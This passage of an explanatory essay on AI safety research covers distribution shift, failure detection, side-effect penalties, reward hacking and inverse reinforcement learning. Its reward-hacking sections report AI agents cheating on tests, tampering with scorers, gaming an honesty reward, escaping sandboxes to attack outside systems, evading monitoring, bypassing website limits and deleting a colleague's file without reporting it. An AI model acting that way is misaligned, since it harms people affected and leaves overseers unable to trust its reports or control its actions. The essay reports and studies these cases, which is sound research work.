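An engineer can work out the second figure using only labeled cases from the first place and unlabeled images from the new place that show how often it is dark there. The weight p*(x)/p₀(x) is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for a day case and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a night case. Of 1,000 labeled cases, the model gets 855 of the 900 day cases right and 50 of the 100 night cases. The weighted number of correct answers is 855/9 + 50 × 9 = 545, or 54.5%.

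The weighted estimate depends almost entirely on the 100 night cases, so its typical error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about one point for the unweighted accuracy from the same 1,000 cases. With less overlap between the old and new data, the method becomes unreliable. If only one old case in 1,000 were a night case, it would get a weight of 900. A sample with a single night case would then give an estimate of 99.5% if the program got that case right and 9.5% if it got it wrong. More than a third of samples of that size would contain no night cases, and weighting the day cases could not make up for their absence.

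Weighting relies on the assumption of covariate shift, which the word "monitor" breaks because the right answer for the same word changes. Giving more weight to every news sentence that contains "monitor" would only increase a model's confidence that the word is a verb.

These limits still apply. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have studied how to estimate performance without labels mainly under strong assumptions about where the change in the data comes from. For language models, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the established corrections cover only changes in variables that a model can capture from the text. Other variables that affect the right answer can bias the estimate.

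### Estimating errors without labels

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, dropped the assumption of covariate shift and tried to estimate a model's risk (its average loss) on new data without labels. This is impossible without some assumption, because the right answers could be anything. They assumed that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. For a medical diagnosis, the views might be a blood test, a scan and a list of symptoms. Among patients with the same disease, a doctor could not then use an odd result on one to predict the others.

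The idea is that independent sources seldom agree by accident. A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three programs each look at one view and answer yes or no, and each is equally accurate for both answers. If program 1 has accuracy a₁, let b₁ = 2a₁ − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect program. Programs 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

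a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = (1 + b₁b₂)/2.

If programs 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32 and b₂b₃ = 0.24. So b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, which means b₁ = 0.8 and program 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for program 2 and 70% for program 3. Two programs would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns.

The square root also has a negative solution, in which the three accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Swapping the meanings of yes and no would leave the agreement rates unchanged. Steinhardt and Liang's general method has the same ambiguity, and they show that no method could resolve it with unlabeled data alone. They therefore report the lowest risk over all ways of renaming the classes, which is correct as long as the model matches the true labels reasonably well.

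Their result covers any number of classes, and losses that reflect a model's confidence as well as its final answer. The loss has to split into a part that depends only on the input and one part for each view:

L = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y).

Independence means that, for a given right answer, the average of a product such as f₁f₂ equals the product of the averages. The algorithm estimates the averages of such products from unlabeled data. It uses them to work out how common each class is and how strongly each view points to class i when the right answer is class j, and then calculates the risk from these results. With k classes, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as k³/ε² in practice, so halving the error takes four times as many. The number is higher when some classes are rare or when a view barely distinguishes between two classes. It does not depend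 on the size of the model or on how much the new data differ from the old.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered to make the assumption true. Each image combined three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and then changed the brightness across the image by increasing amounts. The method accurately estimated the model's error at every level of change, using 10,000 unlabeled test images. It could also retrain the model on those images. Retraining made the model worse when the change was small but much better when it was large, bringing it to about the performance of a model trained with labels from the new distribution.

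The experiment shows that the mathematics works, but not that real data satisfy the assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang call the most restrictive part of their framework. Even the digit 4 has several common shapes, which make the views dependent on one another, though an extension of the method can allow for such subclasses. If all three programs made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the formula above would put their accuracy at 100%, whatever it really was. The paper does not establish how much dependence the method could tolerate. It does state a condition under which an engineer can know how well a model works in a new setting, something Steinhardt had found missing in 2015.

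### Percy Liang's grants

Liang, who had commented on a draft of the essay, won $255,160 in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. The project description seems to address both questions. It proposes models that work across a family of possible settings, methods that recover the process behind the data from partial supervision, and tests that run while a system is in use and switch it to a reasonable fallback when its assumptions fail.

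Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists two publications, the risk-estimation paper and one by Fereshte Khani and colleagues. The second describes a system that translates questions into a formal language and either answers correctly or abstains. It answers only when every rule consistent with its training examples gives the same result. The guarantee of correctness again depends on assumptions about the data, but the system worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. In an interview on the same page, Liang asks, "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" He argues that someone who wants to know how many painkillers to take is better off hearing "I don't know" than a wrong number.

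Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) announced a further $1,337,600 over four years. The possible topics included "Knowing what you don't know", so a well-funded group could work on failure detection within two years of Steinhardt's essay. The reviewers had some disagreements with Liang about which problems mattered most but still recommended the grant.

### Measuring the damage

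Researchers also needed a shared way to measure how much worse models perform in a new setting. Many earlier tests used artificial changes, such as recolored digits. For *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, including Liang, worked with experts in medicine, ecology and other fields to assemble ten datasets with changes that occur in practice. Some new data may simply be harder. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count, so a model might do worse there even if it had trained there. To isolate the effect of the change itself, they compared two models on the same new data where possible, one of which had seen similar data in training.

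The table gives some of their accuracy figures, in percent. The last column shows the best result from three training methods designed to handle such changes.

| Task | What changes | Familiar | Changed | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue slides | hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Recognizing toxic comments | demographic group mentioned (worst case) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
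| Classifying land use from satellites | year and region (worst region) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Judging product reviews | reviewer (10th percentile) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Completing code | software project | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The special methods clearly helped only with the comments, and even there most of the gap to average performance remained. On most of the other datasets they did no better than ordinary training. The drops do not show how often changes of setting hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose cases with large drops and left out several realistic changes that did little harm.

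### Old and new accuracy move together

A more encouraging result came a year later. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of old and new datasets. Existing theory only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, and the limits were loose. In practice the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = s × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

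Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and s and b are the slope and intercept. The R² of the fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 for one set of small photographs and 0.984 for satellite images. Making a model larger, training it longer or adding more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

Ordinary progress therefore carries over to new data, although accuracy there is usually lower. In one exception, models with 95% accuracy on tumor slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models that do better on the old data do worse on the new data.

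Drawing the line also requires labels from the new setting, which an engineer lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Agreement-on-the-Line* by returning to the use of agreement. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, first on old data and then on new. When accuracies lie on a line, these agreement rates do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and computing them requires no labels.

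One example compares ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a later test set meant to be collected in the same way. The accuracy line has s = 0.946 and b = −0.309, so a model that scores 80% on the old photographs should score about 69% on the new ones. The agreement line, with s = 0.972 and b = −0.274, predicts 71%. Such predictions are off by at most two percentage points on average when the pattern holds. The agreement rates show no clear line when it fails, as with the tumor slides, so a user who checks them has some warning. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapted the method to large pretrained models.

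### When agreement misleads

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this line of work. It compared ten ways to predict accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 changed datasets. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with the true ranking. Nine of the ten methods were effective on small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, the kind of change earlier studies had mostly relied on, but none was effective on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations.

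Agreement between networks was among the best methods overall, with a correlation of 0.996 on the repeated ImageNet collection. On the tumor slides its correlation was −0.637, so it tended to rank the worse models higher. It also failed on a set of portraits in which most of the blond people in the training data were women. Networks trained on those portraits use sex to predict hair color and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Several networks that learn this shortcut will agree on the same wrong answers. Steinhardt and Liang's independence assumption rules out this situation. Yu and colleagues conclude that the right approach to the problem is still unclear.

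### Pretraining on almost everything

Since the essay appeared, developers have begun training large models on vast, general collections of text and images before adapting them to particular tasks. Early evidence on whether this pretraining helps with new data was mixed. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet did not change the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data for satellite images. It did change that relationship for wildlife photographs, and it did not make results on tumor slides more predictable.

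Larger collections of training data made a bigger difference. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the standard tests of robustness are no longer hard enough for models such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web. One possible reason is that the training data already included similar pictures. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that perform better on familiar data also tend to perform better on other data. Developers have made real progress on robustness, but more by widening what models see in training than by teaching them to handle unfamiliar data. Narrower systems still fail when the data change. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), classifiers that screen for malicious prompts lost accuracy on unseen datasets, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

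Robustness has advanced much further than failure detection, which pretraining has made harder in one way. Importance weighting requires p₀(x), the distribution of the training data, but outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on. They therefore can't compute the weights or be certain which inputs are new to the model.

### Knowing what a model does not know

Researchers have looked for signs of failure in a model's behavior. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that the internal representations of three small language models lie further apart for batches of questions that the models answer more accurately, even on unfamiliar datasets. But the differences are small. In the largest model, the average distance was 0.089 for batches answered entirely correctly and 0.076 for those with 30% correct.

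Another approach is to correct a model's stated confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this without labels, again using agreement as the signal. When the method was trained on mathematics problems in some languages and tested on problems in others, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models assign to their own words. But the method's formal guarantee holds only when the new questions come from the same distribution as the old, so it does not cover changed data, where a user would need it most.

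A simpler test is whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of difficult factual questions from many fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

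The rates can mislead without the accuracy figures beside them, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate but be useless. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%. When they did answer, GPT-5 was right about 44% of the time and Haiku about 42%. Haiku gave far fewer correct answers overall, but it was almost as reliable when it answered because it declined most questions.

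The test's overall index penalizes wrong guesses, which greatly lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Grok 4 despite their high accuracy. Only three frontier models scored above zero on the index at launch, mainly because the others guessed often. Models may guess partly because developers compete on tests that count only right answers and don't penalize wrong ones.

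## Goals that are too narrow and rewards that are gamed

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt wrote only two sentences about mis-optimization, the danger that a powerful AI pursues too narrow a goal. He admitted that it "may seem implausible at face value", but thought it possible because capabilities are easier to improve than values. He reasoned that an AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and can notice them, but an AI with the wrong goal may never see evidence that the goal is wrong.

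Nobody could test this in 2015, since no AI was very powerful. Amodei and colleagues replaced it with two smaller problems, side effects and reward hacking, which researchers could study in existing systems.

A single task can produce both a side effect and a reward hack. In a test for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, an agent (a language model equipped with software tools) had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that programmers' tools have already produced and can reuse. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The loss is a side effect, because a count of free megabytes doesn't measure harm to the other team. It is also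 a reward hack, because the agent raised the count while making the cache worse for the people who use it. Which label fits better depends on how much of what people wanted counts as part of the task.

### A price on disturbance

The 2016 proposal against side effects subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r(s_t, a_t) − λ × d(s_t, b_t)

Here r is the reward for the task, s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is the agent's action and b_t is a baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for that difference.

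Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for the time it takes to go around a vase. Moving the box changes the room by 4 units, and breaking the vase changes it by another 5. If the robot also loses λ points per unit of change, deducted once at the end, it scores 10 − 9λ for going straight through the vase, 9 − 4λ for going around it and 0 for doing nothing. It goes around the vase only if λ is between 0.2 and 2.25. Below that range it breaks the vase, and above it the robot does nothing. A designer has to find such a range without knowing everything the robot might damage.

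The distance measure needs to be chosen just as carefully. Amodei and colleagues point out that it can determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. In the build cache, a distance that counts changed files would penalize deleting one huge file in use less than deleting 300 small ones that nobody needs, so the penalty would encourage the kind of damage it is meant to prevent.

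The baseline causes its own problems, as Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would change the room. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, that reason disappears, but another problem arises. In a second world, the agent's task is to rescue a vase before it falls off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent lifts it off, collects the reward and then puts it back on the belt to match the baseline.

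Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Under the same rule, the agent has no reason to close a door it opened, since leaving the door open now counts as doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues also proposed a better distance, called relative reachability. Let R(x; y) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y and γ is slightly below 1. If it cannot get there at all, R is 0. The penalty is the average, over all states y, of

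max(0, R(b_t; y) − R(s_t; y)).

The agent gets a small penalty for moving a chair, because it can move the chair back, and a large one for breaking a vase, because it can no longer reach any state where the vase is intact. With the stepwise baseline, this agent avoided both failures on the conveyor belts.

Averaging over all states is impossible in a world of any size. A store of 300 files, each present or absent, already has 2³⁰⁰ states. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli got around this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020) by using a handful of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. The penalty is the average of

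|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. An agent pays for becoming more able to reach these goals as well as for becoming less able, so the penalty also discourages it from gathering power, the part of mis-optimization that a broken vase leaves out. In one of their gridworlds the agent could finish its task only by disabling an off switch, and with the penalty it left the switch alone. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then moved to SafeLife, a much larger set of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), they report that a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects at a modest cost to the task.

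These results are real, and SafeLife gave researchers a shared way to measure the problem. But no company that builds the most capable models has publicly described training them with an impact penalty. One likely reason is that a coding agent's job is to change things, often thousands of lines at once, and the penalties treat an unwanted file much like one that a team depends on. Another is that estimating what an agent could still achieve is far harder on the open internet than in a grid world.

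Developers state the boundaries explicitly instead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. Every prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope, and a monitor must end any run that leaves that scope. This is sensible, but it still requires people to specify the limits case by case, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

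### Better optimizers, worse results

"Concrete Problems" lists several causes of reward hacking that should get worse as agents improve. A more complicated agent has more possible strategies, so it is more likely that one of them exploits a flaw. A reward that a neural network has learned may be absurdly high for some strange input, and a stronger optimizer is more likely to find that input. The reward also has to be physically implemented, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can affect enough of its environment could tamper with it.

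Steinhardt returned to the question with Alexander Pan and Kush Bhatia in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built faulty rewards into simulations of traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood glucose management and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training time, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one.

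In one traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards average speed. Suppose that 20 cars are traveling at 30 meters per second and that letting one more in slows all 21 to 27. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead, the average is 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward than merging, even though the stopped car never arrives. In the simulation, smaller models merged, while larger ones learned to stop.

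Sometimes behavior shifted abruptly past a certain level of capability and the true reward fell sharply, so tests on a weaker model would have given no warning. This is the closest thing to experimental support for Steinhardt's worry that capabilities can improve without values improving too. However, the experimenters deliberately put the flaws in these simulations, so the results do not show how common such flaws are in practice.

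### How often agents cheat

Gamed rewards are common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's files. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs.

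The models cheated less when told not to. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Cheating also shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested models for cheating and found it in every one. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. CyberScoop reported that the institute found no relationship between cheating and capability and suspected that developers' training techniques were responsible. When users challenged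 the models, fewer than half of the replies called the cheating wrong.

This need not contradict the traffic experiments. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt kept the faulty reward fixed and changed the agent, whereas the institute compared finished products whose developers had trained them on different tasks and put different amounts of effort into preventing cheating. A developer can offset the effect of greater capability, at least for a while.

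Gray Swan's results support the same conclusion. Its test uses ordinary tasks instead of hacking exercises, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table shows some of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
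|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, and the rate for Claude Opus fell by more than two thirds between versions 5 and 5.5. Small differences mean little, since the interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data. Otherwise, developers could engage in reward hacking themselves by improving the score without improving the behavior.

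Agents that rarely misbehave on ordinary tasks may still do so under pressure. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone.

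Amodei and colleagues (2016) suggested detecting reward hacking with "trip wires", weaknesses that designers plant on purpose and then monitor. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, uses a similar method to measure hacking, planting hacks in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Human reviewers and language-model judges are both unreliable at detecting this. Trip wires work only as long as the agent cannot recognize them. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda from MIRI, argued that a method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system not knowing something it could discover.

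### What a model learns from cheating

More worryingly, cheating in training may change how a model behaves elsewhere. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning in thousands of environments. Each environment is a task with an automatic reward, and a flawed one rewards cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed its Claude Mythos Preview model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before these behaviors began.

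By then Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacks, broken tasks and faulty configuration. It still missed some problems because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. It then tested the model in simulations, some of them drawing on that summer's cybersecurity incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated computers, including those of outside companies. It would tamper with its own reward function, evade safety monitoring and give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. The model behaved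 worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the extra training caused the change. The cause could be the hackable environments or further reinforcement learning in general, though a general effect is less likely given how much reinforcement learning the public models have had. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic also found that training aimed at alignment can greatly reduce the effect. The result is therefore useful for showing what happens when nobody intervenes, but it does not predict how products will behave.

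### Trying things on live systems

Before 2016, the standard approach to safe exploration, the problem of a robot that learns by trying dangerous things, was constrained reinforcement learning. In this approach, an agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Alex Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced a benchmark called Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its simulated robots drive to goals and push boxes past obstacles such as vases. Simple methods that increase the penalty for each collision until the robot stays within its limit did better than a more sophisticated method. A limit on the expected cost still allows occasional disasters, and the robots exceed it while they are learning. The problem then lost much of its urgency,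 because language models learn first from stored text and afterwards mostly in sandboxes, where a bad attempt breaks nothing of value. It became more urgent again when agents began to act on live systems.

Anthropic disclosed such a case on 9 October 2026. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that they submitted forms and worked around restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to the US government. The White House responded with a directive for AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

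Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Keeping the learner away from anything it could break is the oldest answer to the problem of safe exploration. Customers who want an agent to fill in forms for them can't use that approach.

### Bugs or a common cause

In 2016 a skeptic could say that every bad objective is one designer's mistake and that the designer should fix it. Much of the recent evidence fits this view. Anthropic traced reward hacking to particular environments and repaired them. In the build cache example, a rule against deleting files in use would have been enough. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low rates of reward hacking, which suggests that careful work is effective, and nobody needed a general theory of objectives to achieve those rates.

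But the view underestimates what happens after a mistake. Once a model has learned to cheat from a flawed environment, fixing the environment doesn't remove the behavior, which is why Anthropic had to discard three days of training. The model that learned from 80 flawed environments misbehaved in simulations very different from ordinary coding tasks. When Kouremetis's models were warned against one kind of cheating, they moved toward another. Mistakes also keep occurring because companies need new environments faster than people can vet them. Each flaw is a bug, but a training process that rewards whatever scores well turns it into a more general problem. Amodei and colleagues were right to treat the causes as a research topic, even though most of the remedies used so far are good engineering.

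Steinhardt's mis-optimization also requires great power, which none of these systems had. The closest parallel is a group of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Confusion was part of the cause, because testers had wrongly told the models in some exercises that they had no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

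Anthropic argues that the incidents are less severe because the models only tried to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. This is a fair point against fears of an AI with secret plans, but it is less reassuring about mis-optimization, because the AI in Steinhardt's scenario can do harm with only a narrow goal and enough power.

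## Learning human values instead of writing them down

A narrow goal is dangerous partly because nothing in the world pushes a capable system to give it up. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt built his most distinctive argument on this point. Suppose a robot in a nursing home believes that the painkillers are in the kitchen. It opens the cupboard, finds none and corrects the belief. Now suppose its goal is to keep complaints to a minimum, when everyone wanted the patients to be comfortable. It predicts that sedated patients will complain less, sedates them and turns out to be right, so nothing it observes gives it a reason to change its goal.

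Steinhardt argues that capabilities are easier to improve than values. A learner improves where something regularly exposes its mistakes, and reality does this for beliefs but only weakly for values. He calls this asymmetry "fundamental", meaning that it does not depend on the technology of 2015. That technology increased the asymmetry, because programmers wrote the goals of almost every system by hand.

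Developers choose the loss function, so they can penalize a robot for sedating patients as well as for misplacing the painkillers. But people have to supply the penalty for sedation, and they can do so only where they notice the harm, whereas the robot can find a cupboard empty whether or not anyone is checking. The penalty also depends only on behavior, so a robot that stops sedating patients to avoid it earns the same reward as one that has adopted their comfort as its goal. The asymmetry therefore remains in a weaker form, as a difference in who has to provide the corrections and how much they reveal.

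### Reasoning backward from behavior

Steinhardt mentions only one exception to hand-written goals, inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had described in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a given reward, while the inverse method starts with behavior and looks for a reward under which it makes sense.

The algorithm watches a person choose action a₀ in situation s₀, a₁ in s₁ and so on. For each candidate reward R it calculates

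P(R | behavior) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R).

P(R) is how plausible the reward seemed beforehand, and each later factor is the chance that someone with that reward would act as the person did. To calculate those factors, the algorithm needs a model of how people turn wishes into actions. Most researchers assume that people pick the best action, with some random noise.

Many rewards can fit the same behavior. Suppose Maria can walk to work by road in 10 minutes or through a park in 12, and always takes the park. If each minute costs her 1 point, the park must be worth more than 2 points to her, but 3 and 300 fit equally well. She might also choose that route because she dislikes traffic or likes a bakery by the park gate. Further observations can settle some of this. If she still takes the park when a detour stretches it to 15 minutes but switches to the road at 17, the park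 is worth between 5 and 7 points. Her choice on a day when the bakery is closed helps show whether the bakery is the reason. But these inferences all assume that Maria chooses sensibly, and she might hate the park and go that way out of habit.

### Wrong models of people

Steinhardt returned to the subject in 2017 with Owain Evans, who was researching how to infer the preferences of imperfect agents. They consider inverse reinforcement learning promising, but they show how an algorithm that misjudges what people can do, know or plan will misjudge what they value. For example, if someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk.

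They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do it at once or never. After six days, an algorithm that allowed only for random noise in her choices assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. A second algorithm also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

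Such errors may not show up as bad predictions. Suppose a student does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A perfect theory based on her real goal would be right every time, but a few small mistakes about how she pursues that goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong values.

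Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, so even unlimited data would not refute it. But an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would not serve him well. People recognize this because they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn such insight into formal assumptions.

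Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard models of how people's preferences relate to what they do, such as perfect choice or perfect choice with noise, are far too simple.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists facing many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this does not work for inferring a person's preferences from their behavior. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The task is to find the right pair among all those for which p(R) matches what the person does, and every possible reward has some planner that produces a match.

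Here are three explanations of Maria's walks:

| How Maria chooses | What she values |
|---|---|
| Takes the best option | The park is worth 6 points and each minute costs 1 |
| Takes the worst option | The park costs 6 points and each minute is worth 1 |
| Follows a fixed rule: the park if it takes under 16 minutes, otherwise the road | Nothing |

All three predict the same route for every possible detour, so no experiment with detours can separate them.

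Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any explanation has to generate the person's behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. The fixed-rule explanation is close to this minimum because it adds only the claim that the person values nothing. An explanation that separates a real person's values from their biases also has to specify which is which, and the behavior does not contain that information. It will probably be longer, so simplicity favors the fixed rule. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so simplicity can barely distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

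The possible harm is large. If the most that any policy could lose under any reward is 100 points, then whatever an assistant does, there is some reward consistent with everything it has observed under which it loses at least 50.

The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. The argument also doesn't show that values are unknowable, since nobody who knows Maria would think that she hates parks and always does what she hates. People often agree when they judge each other's lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which no one can get from observation alone, and they compare this to David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is".

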